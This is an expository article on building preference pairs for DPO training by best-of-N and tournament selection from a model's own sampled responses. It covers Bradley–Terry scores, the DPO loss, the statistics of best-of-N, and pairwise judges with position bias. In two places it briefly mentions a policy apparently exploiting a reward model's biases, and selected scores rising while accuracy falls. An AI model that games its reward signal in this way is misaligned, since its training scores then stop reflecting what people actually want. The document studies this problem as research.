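# Best-of-N and Tournament Selection for Building Preference Pairs from Sampled Responses

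## How sampled responses become preference pairs

A language model first learns to continue text, and its developers then adjust it toward the responses that people prefer. Much of this second stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen (the better) and one marked rejected (the worse). Collecting these labels from people is slow and expensive, so many developers now have the model generate the responses and another model label them. This turns a list of prompts into training data without new human labels, but the quality of that data depends heavily on the model that ranks the responses.

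Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. For each prompt, a developer samples N responses from the policy, which is the language model being trained. A reward model trained on preferences gives each response a numerical score. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen response in the pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The developer then trains the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Five responses per prompt are common, but the number can be much higher. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) sampled 64 responses for each of 20,000 prompts, or 1.28 million responses in each language they trained on.

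The N responses to one prompt form the candidate pool, and the distribution they are sampled from is the base distribution. The responses differ because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.7 moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.88 and 0.12. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so all N responses are the same and can't be ranked. The base distribution is therefore the policy at a particular temperature. Xiao and colleagues sampled at 0.8, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.7 for one model and 0.1 for another.

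Suppose that N is 8 and that the reward model scores the pool like this:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The usual recipe gives the pair (A, H), with A chosen and H rejected. The margin, or difference between their scores, is 3.5.

### What the scores mean

The numbers get their meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise. It holds that each response has a score r, and that the probability of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

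P(A preferred to H) = σ(r_A − r_H), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the pair (A, H) it gives σ(3.5), or about 0.971. For A and B, whose scores differ by only 0.4, it gives 0.599, which is fairly close to even odds. Adding 10 to all eight scores would change neither figure, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The 0.971 is the reward model's estimate, and the formula can't show whether the model is calibrated well enough that 97 in 100 people would prefer A to H.

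To train a reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, fitting the scores to people's choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a language model that already wrote summaries, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on pairs of summaries that people had compared. The loss on each pair is −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c is the score of the summary the person chose and r_r is the score of the one they rejected. With the scores above, the loss would be 0.03 if the person chose A over H and 3.53 if they chose H. In the second case, training would push the two scores toward each other. Two labelers in that project agreed on only about 72% of comparisons, and such disagreement is one reason to model preference as a probability.

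A pairwise judge instead reads two responses together and outputs either which is better or the probability that the first is better. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trained an 11-billion-parameter judge to output one of two letters and used the probability of the first letter as the probability of preference. They shuffled the order of the responses during training because a judge can otherwise learn a bias toward one position. The judge agreed with held-out human comparisons 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for assistant dialogue.

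A ranker that compares responses in pairs can also be used to give each response a score. Liu and colleagues compare every candidate with one fixed baseline response, give the baseline a score of zero, and invert the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a win probability p becomes the score log(p / (1 − p)). If a judge gave A a 0.891 probability of beating the baseline, A's score would be 2.1, as in the table. This conversion assumes the Bradley–Terry model holds, but a judge's verdicts may not fit any single set of scores. For example, a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

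### What DPO does with the pair

Before DPO, developers mostly used reinforcement learning, in which the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to get higher scores. To keep the policy from drifting toward whatever the reward model scored highly, they subtracted from the score a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy π, of the natural logarithm of how much more probable each response is under π than under a frozen reference copy π_ref, and it is measured in nats. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the new policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing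 onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Its best possible solution has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. β sets how close the policy must stay to the reference. In the example, β = 1 multiplies the odds of A over H by e^3.5, about 33. With β = 0.5, the factor is e^7, about 1,100.

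Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs the other way and expresses the reward through the policy, as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, here for the pair (A, H):

loss = −log σ( β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(H | x) / π_ref(H | x)) )

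The first ratio is the factor by which training has multiplied A's probability under the reference, and the second ratio is the same for H. Each logarithm times β is an implicit reward, the score that the policy's probabilities imply for that response. Subtracting the second reward from the first gives an implicit margin, σ turns the margin into a probability that A is better, and −log turns that probability into a penalty.

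At the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose after some training the log-probability of A has risen by 2 nats and that of H has fallen by 3. With β = 0.1, the margin is now 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. Each gradient step raises the probability of A and lowers that of H. The step is weighted by the probability the policy still assigns to the wrong order, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

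The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If A had fallen by 1 nat and H by 6, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the chosen response would have become less likely. The loss also doesn't use the scores 2.1 and −1.4. The derivation assumes that A is labeled better with probability 0.971, but the pipeline always labels A better, and would do the same if A were paired with B.

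### Why the model's own responses

DPO can train a model on any preference pairs, including those in free public datasets of human comparisons, which Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse. But the responses in those datasets come from other models, and the model being trained (the policy) may almost never write anything like them. Researchers call such responses off-policy, and they call responses sampled from the policy itself on-policy.

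*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes the problem in terms of coverage, the average probability of the dataset's responses under the reference model. The lower the coverage, the harder it is for the learner to discover responses that deserve a high reward. *P²-DPO* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that DPO cannot learn a response the reference would never generate, because the response's implicit reward goes to infinity as its reference probability goes to zero, and the gradient vanishes. This is right in the limit, but it is less clear that it describes ordinary training. The policy starts out equal to the reference, so the ratio of policy to reference probability is initially 1 for both responses, and the pair gets its full weight of 0.5 however unlikely the responses are.

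Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on pairs built from its own responses, and it beat the starting model in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. When they repeated the whole pipeline with responses from a different model, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and often there was no gain or a slight loss. They attribute the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than to the quality of the responses. That conclusion may be premature, because the substitute model was a third of the size and they did not run the swap in the other direction.

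*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) addresses that doubt in another way. The experimenters saved all the data from an online run, which keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, then shuffled it and trained a fresh model on it offline. The offline model still did clearly worse, even though coverage was identical. Building a dataset entirely from the responses of a policy that had already trained for 4,000 steps didn't help much either. Good responses from elsewhere therefore don't replace responses that match the policy's current output.

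*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of this. In its algorithm, the current policy generates two responses per prompt, an oracle labels them, DPO updates the policy, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Each update moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and is more informative. The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for a learner that uses only the original model's responses. At ε = 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000, each multiplied by the same coverage constant. The result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simple class of policies and an exact oracle.

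*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the policy DPO converges to is independent of the sampling distribution only when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the distribution the responses are sampled from affects the final policy, even with infinite data.

Constant resampling may not help when the labels come from a reward model instead of an oracle. In a small test on Danish tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, while training on a fixed set of on-policy pairs gained about 0.6 points. They suspect that the policy was learning to exploit the reward model's biases, and call the result suggestive.

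### From choosing answers to building pairs

Best-of-N was first used to choose a model's final answer. Stiennon and colleagues sampled N summaries at temperature 0.7, scored them and kept the top one. This was a simple alternative to reinforcement learning and needed no further training. A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) applied it to a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering questions. In 68% of comparisons, people preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer from the same version of GPT-3. The figure was 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

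The next step was to train on the winning responses. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* describes a procedure in which a developer samples completions, keeps the top-scoring ones, and fine-tunes the model on them with the ordinary loss for imitating text. Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 both used it. The name comes loosely from statistics, where rejection sampling means accepting each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow a target distribution. Liu and colleagues use the term in that stricter sense. They accept responses with probabilities chosen so that the accepted ones approximate samples from the optimal policy above, and their method becomes best-of-N as β goes to zero.

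Training a model to imitate only A leaves H unused. In 2023, DPO, SLiC-HF (which ranked its candidates by a tournament) and the method of Liu and colleagues used the rejected response as well, by training on pairs. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on only its best responses lowered its score in every language, by more than ten points in Italian, while DPO on pairs never lowered either of their models' scores by more than 1.3 points. Part of that difference may come from the training settings, because the fine-tuning runs used a learning rate forty times higher. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies the same selection to longer outputs. It scores whole runs of a research agent and pairs each of the top two with each of the bottom two, which in the example would give (A, G), (A, H), (B, G) and (B, H).

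The selected response, A, can be used in three ways. A developer can show it to a user, which leaves the model unchanged but requires generating eight responses to every question. Training the policy on A, with or without H, requires the eight responses only during training, but if A won because the reward model misjudged it, the policy can learn that mistake and repeat it on other prompts. A can also be used to train a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues sent best-of-N summaries to their labelers, along with many others. The comparisons used to train their final reward models included 602 between a best-of-128 summary and one written by a person, and 582 between best-of-128 and best-of-256 summaries. People judged which summary was better, so the old reward model affected only which summaries they saw.

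## What taking the best of N does to a distribution

Picking the highest-scoring of N responses means sampling from a new distribution, in which high-scoring responses are more common than under the original policy. This distribution has a short formula that can be used to derive both its win rate against the original policy and its distance from that policy.

### The probability that a response wins

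For a possible response y to a prompt, the inclusive score quantile F is the probability that a fresh response from the base distribution scores at or below y, and the strict score quantile F⁻ is the probability that it scores below y. If no two different responses have the same score, F − F⁻ is the base probability of y.

The N draws are independent, so all of them score at or below y with probability F^N, and all of them score strictly below y with probability (F⁻)^N. When the first event happens without the second, y is in the pool and nothing beats it. This gives the formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take as their starting point:

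P(y is the best of N) = F^N − (F⁻)^N

The worst of N works the same way from the other end. All N draws score at or above y with probability (1 − F⁻)^N, and strictly above it with probability (1 − F)^N. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, use the resulting mirror formula:

P(y is the worst of N) = (1 − F⁻)^N − (1 − F)^N

Beirami and colleagues illustrate best-of-N with a toy model that has only three responses. With their base probabilities, the two formulas give:

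| | Low-scoring response | Middle response | High-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Best of 2 | 0.090 | 0.720 | 0.190 |
| Best of 8 | under 0.001 | 0.430 | 0.570 |
| Worst of 8 | 0.942 | 0.058 | under 0.001 |

The middle response becomes more likely at N = 2 and less likely at N = 8, because larger pools usually contain something better.

A real language model has an enormous number of possible responses, most of them very improbable, so F and F⁻ are nearly equal and one number u can stand for both. A response drawn from the base distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale from 0 to 1. The highest of N such draws falls below u with probability u^N, and the slope of that function is the density of the winner:

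density of the best of N at score quantile u = N·u^(N−1)

If u is a response's quantile by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the best of N has density N·u^(N−1) and the worst of N has density N·(1 − u)^(N−1). The density is the factor by which selection multiplies a response's probability. When selecting the best of 8, a response at the top becomes 8 times as likely, and one at the median becomes a sixteenth as likely. The factor is 1 at u = 0.743, so only the top 26% of responses become more likely. Half of the winners come from the top 8.3%.

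Best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by at most N, so best-of-8 can raise a one-in-a-million probability to at most eight in a million. A pool of 8 has a 7.7% chance of containing a response from the top 1% of the base distribution, and a pool of 64 has a 47% chance.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* that the exact factor for a discrete response also depends only on F and F⁻. A developer can therefore estimate it by sampling and scoring, even when the model's provider doesn't reveal the response probabilities. The developer can reuse one large pool of scored responses for every smaller N. In a pool of 64 responses with distinct scores, the top response is the best in 1/8 of all subsets of eight, and the second is the best in 1/9. Weighting each response by its share gives an estimate of what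 best-of-8 would produce.

### Win rate and KL divergence

Suppose the best of N is compared with one fresh response from the base distribution, using the same scores to decide the winner. If there are no ties, each of the N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest. The best of N loses only when the fresh response scores highest, which has probability 1/(N + 1), so its win rate is N/(N + 1). This is also the average quantile of the best of N's score in the base distribution. In the pool of eight scored earlier, A's expected quantile is 8/9 and H's is 1/9.

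Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a reason to measure a policy by its win rate. They prove that the win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation that both respects the preferences in comparison data and weights each response by how often the model produces it. Average reward meets both conditions only if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

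The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of N·u^(N−1), which is log N + (N − 1) log u. The winner's u is below e^(−t) with probability e^(−Nt), so −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/N. Substituting that mean gives

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The table's third measure is the expected maximum of N standard normal scores. If the reward model's scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, this is how many standard deviations above their mean the highest of N scores will be on average.

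| N | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Expected maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1.204 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.175 | 2.34 |

Returns diminish quickly. Doubling N from 2 to 4 raises the win rate by 13.3 points, while doubling it from 8 to 16 raises it by only 5.2. Each doubling also increases the KL divergence by more than the last, with the increase approaching log 2, or 0.693 nats. The expected maximum grows without limit, but only about as fast as √(2 log N), so once N is large, doubling the expected maximum requires raising N to roughly the fourth power.

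A developer could also keep sampling until a response clears a fixed score. Beirami and colleagues show that if a share w of base responses clears the threshold, this method takes 1/w draws on average. The accepted response beats a base response with probability 1 − w/2, and the KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/w). At w = 1/8, the method takes an average of eight draws, the same number as best-of-8, and wins more often (0.938), but its KL divergence is higher, at 2.08 nats. If the threshold is lowered until the divergence matches that of best-of-8, the win rate is only 0.850. The better method therefore depends on whether computation or drift from the base policy is the tighter constraint.

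### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues and several later papers treated log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound for discrete responses. A response with base probability p occupies a stretch of length p on the quantile scale. In the formula, the density N·u^(N−1) rises within that stretch, but a policy can only make the whole response more or less likely. The true divergence therefore depends on the average density over each stretch. Averaging removes some of the variation in the density, so the true divergence can't exceed the formula's value.

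For a model with two equally likely responses, best-of-N picks the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−N). The divergence cannot exceed log 2, its value when the model always gives the better response. At N = 64 the formula gives 3.175 nats, more than four times that limit. The win rate cannot exceed 0.75 because half of the fresh responses are the same as the winner and tie with it.

The formula's error depends on how often the base model repeats a response. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two draws from the base distribution are identical. If that probability is one in 100,000, the error at N = 8 is at most 0.0011 nats. The probability is probably well below that for long open-ended answers, but it is higher for short factual ones. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around N = 20 with a 9-billion-parameter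 model. For such prompts, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimate that also uses the base probability of the winning response. It came close to the exact divergence in their examples, and they conjecture that on average it is never too low.

Earlier comparisons that used the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-N drifts, and its actual trade-off between reward and drift is at least as good as those comparisons showed.

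### Close to the highest possible win rate

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, ask how high a win rate a policy can reach at a given KL divergence. They consider the class of policies that multiply each response's base probability by a non-decreasing function of its score and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. Best-of-N belongs to this class because it multiplies by N·u^(N−1), which rises with the score. The optimal policy in the derivation of DPO also belongs to it, because it multiplies by exp(r/β).

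Any policy's win rate against the base distribution is the average score quantile of its responses. Maximizing the win rate at a fixed divergence is therefore the same problem as KL-regularized reward maximization, with the quantile u in place of the reward. The solution multiplies each base probability by exp(cu), where a larger c allows more divergence, and then rescales. Its win rate is

1 − 1/c + 1/(e^c − 1)

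The exponential solution matches the divergence of best-of-2 when c is about 2.29. Its win rate is then 0.676, the highest possible at that divergence, compared with 0.667 for best-of-2. For best-of-8, c is about 9.05 and the win rates are 0.8897 and 0.8889. Gui and colleagues find that the gap is largest at N = 2, where it is still under one percentage point, and call best-of-N "essentially optimal". In their abstract, they claim this only within the class, but their argument supports a broader claim because the exponential solution beats every other policy at the same divergence, in or out of the class.

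The theorem treats scores as continuous, and an appendix shows that the resulting error shrinks as individual responses become less probable. A more serious limitation is that KL divergence is a proxy for how much the model changes in unintended ways. In the paper's experiments, the estimated divergence did not reflect large changes in response length.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Gui and colleagues also train a model to produce the best-of-N distribution in a single draw. Their method, BoNBoN, takes the best and worst responses from each pool. It combines an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best response with a squared loss on the pair, adapted from IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO.

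The squared loss needs a target. Under the best-of-N distribution, the probability of a response at quantile u is N·u^(N−1) times its base probability. One can therefore calculate how much the log-probability of the best response should rise relative to that of the worst. On average, the answer is

(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

For N = 8 this is 7 × 2.593, or about 18.15 nats. The loss is the squared difference between the policy's actual change and this number. The DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit margin grows, but this loss is lowest at a finite margin that theory sets without tuning.

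Both responses can become less likely under this loss, as with DPO. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The fine-tuning term prevents this by keeping the best response probable. Gui and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally.

The BoNBoN experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and pools of eight responses, on dialogue and summarization tasks. Fine-tuning on the best responses alone brought only marginal improvement. DPO and IPO could reach win rates comparable to BoNBoN's, but at those settings the models drifted much further from the original model, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. Training on the best and worst responses in each pool worked substantially better than training on the original datasets' responses. The same reward model ranked the training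 responses and scored the results, so the experiments show that a model can learn the best-of-N distribution for a given scoring function, but not that people would prefer its answers.

### The exponentially tilted policy

The optimal policy of KL-regularized training, with its factor of exp(r/β), is called the exponentially tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that this policy gives the highest average reward at its KL divergence. Best-of-N gives nearly the highest win rate. These goals differ because a win rate depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves best-of-N unchanged but has the same effect on the tilted policy as halving β.

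The size of the difference depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a standard normal distribution, tilting shifts the curve up by 1/β and produces a divergence of 1/(2β²). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* gives a discrete example, with three responses whose base probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The table compares the two policies in both cases, with β set so that the tilted policy has the same divergence as best-of-8.

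| Scores | Policy | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | Best-of-8 | 1.42 | 0.889 |
| Standard normal | Tilted | 1.55 | 0.864 |
| Three responses | Best-of-8 | 0.370 | 0.845 |
| Three responses | Tilted | 0.486 | 0.779 |

In the example with three responses, best-of-8 gives the middle response a probability of 0.56, since it outranks three quarters of the base distribution. The middle response's reward is barely higher than the worst response's, so the tilted policy gives it only 0.15 and puts most of the probability on the top response. Neither policy is better in general. The tilted policy makes use of the scores' sizes when they are meaningful, but best-of-N loses almost nothing when only the scores' order can be trusted.

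The two policies coincide for one shape of score distribution. Setting N·u^(N−1) proportional to exp(r/β) and solving for the reward gives r = b + β(N − 1) log u, where b is the highest possible score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for distinct, continuous scores this is the only case in which the two are exactly equal. With N = 8 and β = 0.1, the median response would score 0.49 below the maximum and a response at the tenth percentile 1.61 below it. Scores would have to cluster near the maximum and become sparser below it, and nothing in reward model training ensures that shape.

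Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that the two policies become close for very long responses when each token depends only on a limited context and the reward is a sum of local terms. This result has little relevance to pools of eight, because N must grow exponentially with response length. Allowing 0.1 nats of divergence per token over 100 tokens already requires N = e^10, about 22,000. The closeness is also measured per token, so the total difference between the policies may still be large.

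To approximate the tilted policy, a developer can choose the winner from the pool at random, giving each candidate a probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the resulting distribution approaches the tilted policy as N grows, and that the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Liu and colleagues use rejection sampling to target the same policy. Small values of β require much larger pools because the tilted policy then concentrates on responses that a small pool rarely contains.

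### What the theorems assume

The formulas require N independent draws from one fixed distribution, so they don't hold exactly if a developer removes duplicates from the pool or mixes responses from several models. They also require distinct scores. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 produces many ties, and if it gives a fifth of all responses the top grade, no value of N can raise the win rate above 0.9.

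The win rate of N/(N + 1) also counts a narrow win as a full win, because Gui and colleagues define the preferred response as the one with the higher score. People don't always choose the higher-scoring response. If scores were standard normal and preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the best of 8 over a fresh response only about three quarters of the time, even if the reward model were perfect.

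The most consequential assumption is that the same score is used to select the winner and to evaluate it. A reward model that assigned every response a random number would give best-of-8 the same win rate of 0.889 by its own scores, and the same KL divergence of 1.204 nats, but people would prefer the selected response over a single random sample only half the time. The theorems describe how selection moves probability toward high scores, and they hold whether or not the score is meaningful.

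Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two base responses is better. Since best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, the true win rate can fall below N/(N + 1) by at most N times this error. For N = 8, the true win rate is at least 0.809 if the error is 1%, but the guarantee drops to 0.489 if the error is 5%, which is no better than not selecting at all. The worst case occurs when the reward model's mistakes are concentrated among the responses it ranks highest. The guarantee weakens as N grows. On grade-school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the winner's score kept rising with N while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

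## Ranking candidates by round-robin and knockout tournaments

A reward model that gives each response a fixed score can rank N candidates in N calls. A tournament based on those scores would return the same winner, because the highest-scoring response would win every match. Tournaments are useful when the ranker is a pairwise judge, which compares only two responses at a time. The developer then has to choose which pairs to submit and how to turn the verdicts into a ranking.

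Comparing responses also takes more compute than scoring them. A pool of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and the judge has to read two responses in every call. The extra compute is worthwhile only if comparisons are more accurate than scores.

### Comparing versus scoring

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested this with two Google models as judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. They judged 2,046 written descriptions of how simulated lunar landings continued from a given moment, with the simulator's reward as the true standard. Each judge scored descriptions from 0 to 10, compared them in pairs, and ranked them in groups. The table shows the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly, with a tie counting as half correct.

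| Judge | Scoring each | Ranking the group | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Scoring did worse largely because of ties. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of all pairs had equal scores. On pairs with different scores, the figures imply an accuracy of about 61% for Flash and 63% for Flash-Lite, much closer to the results for comparing. A trained reward model outputs real numbers, which almost never tie, so the results apply more to prompted judges that grade on a short scale than to reward models.

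When two descriptions were nearly equal in quality, all three methods were close to chance. Comparing had its advantage of 10 to 15 points on pairs that clearly differed. This matters for candidate pools because responses from one policy are often similar. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that as a policy improved, a judge's scores fell within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and repeated scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses. Comparing responses avoids the problem of scores in a narrow range, but Yu's result suggests that it can't help much when the responses are close in quality.

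Two other experiments kept the judge fixed and changed only what it was asked to do. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, had three Llama models grade exam answers and translations, both one at a time and in the matches of a knockout tournament. A text's tournament grade was its average grade across its matches. The average correlation with expert grades rose from 0.405 with individual grading to 0.475 with the tournament. The exception was the largest judge, with 70 billion parameters, whose correlation on translations fell from 0.397 to 0.268. Sandan and colleagues suggest that the translations were easy enough for this model to grade one at a time, and that a second text only added noise.

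Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, used several verifiers, each checking one aspect of a solution, such as its logical soundness. Having the verifiers compare solutions in a knockout gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of task and generating model. The alternatives included having the same verifiers approve or reject each solution separately, and using a trained reward model.

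The case for pairwise comparison is less clear when the alternative is a good reward model. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a pairwise judge trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before choosing the better response, with a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. On RewardBench, a collection of labelled preference pairs, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 91.2% and a version trained to answer without reasoning scored 90.4%, both below the 94.3% of an ordinary 27-billion-parameter reward model. But the reasoning judge was better at picking a correct answer from 32 candidates on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, succeeding 77.4% of the time against the reward model's 55.8%. That test did not include the judge that answers without reasoning, so the gain could come from the reasoning rather than the comparison.

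Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, also report a large advantage for pairwise judges over trained models that score one translation at a time. Their judges were commercial language models, probably far more capable than the scoring models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise comparison. The advantage was also smaller for choosing a winner than for ranking the whole pool. For Chinese, the judge whose rankings agreed best with human ratings picked the top-rated of eight translations 17.7% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the best of the scoring models and 12.5% for random choice.

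### Round-robin

A round-robin compares every pair in the pool, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The results go in an N-by-N win matrix, where the entry in row i and column j shows how response i did against response j. The entry can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the judge's probability that i is better.

The simplest way to rank the candidates is Copeland's method, which counts each candidate's wins, or its wins minus its losses. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to Ramon Llull, who proposed it for elections in the thirteenth century. If the judge gives probabilities, a developer can instead average each candidate's win probabilities, so that a 0.95 counts for more than a 0.55.

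A Bradley–Terry model gives each of the N candidates a score, chosen so that the predicted win probabilities best match the results in the matrix. In a complete round-robin, the best fit makes each candidate's expected number of wins equal its observed number, so it ranks the candidates as the row averages do. The model is more useful when some pairs are missing, because it accounts for the strength of each candidate's opponents.

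Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same logistic curve but change after every match. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if it had the lower rating. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the matches, unlike those from a Bradley–Terry fit.

These methods can disagree when the judge's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the judge gives X a 0.9 probability of beating Y, Y a 0.6 probability of beating Z, and Z a 0.6 probability of beating X.

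| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Wins | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Y | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.50 |

Copeland's method gives a three-way tie, while the row averages rank X first, Z second and Y third. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order as the row averages, with scores of about 0.42 for X, 0 for Z and −0.42 for Y. Those scores imply that X beats Z and Z beats Y, each with probability 0.60, but the judge put both probabilities at 0.40. The fit therefore reverses two of the judge's verdicts, though any fit to a cycle has to reverse at least one.

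A knockout does no better, because the draw alone decides the result. With three candidates, one sits out the first match and then plays the winner. If the judge always picks the response it rates as more likely to be better, Z wins when X and Y play first, X wins when Y and Z play first, and Y wins when X and Z play first. In each case, the winner is the response that sat out the first match.

A cycle in the verdicts can arise by chance, even if the judge's underlying preferences aren't cyclic. If three responses are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Repeating the comparisons would distinguish the two cases, since a cycle that came from chance would tend to disappear.

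### Position bias

A pairwise judge can favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Wu and colleagues measured how often a judge changed its verdict when they swapped the order of two translations. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 10% to 14% of pairs, depending on the language and on whether it reasoned first. GPT-5.4 did so for about 17%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash for 45% to 51%, close to the 50% expected from random verdicts.

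The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls to 56 for a round-robin of eight and 14 for a knockout. Guan and Du keep a verdict only if both orders agree, and otherwise choose at random. Wu and colleagues add up the results from both orders, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues add up the scores that the judge gives each response. In the experiment by Sandan and colleagues, the correlation was 0.441 without judging both orders, so doing so accounted for about half of the tournament's advantage over individual grading.

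A remedy that takes less compute is to judge each pair once, in a random order. Across many matches, each response then gains from its position about as often as it loses, although this doesn't correct individual verdicts. Yu tested how label errors affect reinforcement learning by corrupting about a quarter of the comparison labels in different ways. The lunar lander's final score was 262 with clean labels, 250 with errors from position bias, 258 with errors concentrated on near-ties, and only 70 with errors spread randomly across all pairs.

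That robustness depends on averaging over many comparisons. In a knockout, a response that loses one match because of its position is eliminated, so judging each pair in both orders is more valuable there.

Comparing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, which is another reason to avoid large round-robins. Wu and colleagues had eight translations from each of two models. A full round-robin of all 16, in both orders, would have taken 240 calls. They instead ran a round-robin within each group of eight and then compared each group's winner with the other group's candidates, which took 142 calls.

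### Two pairwise judges in practice

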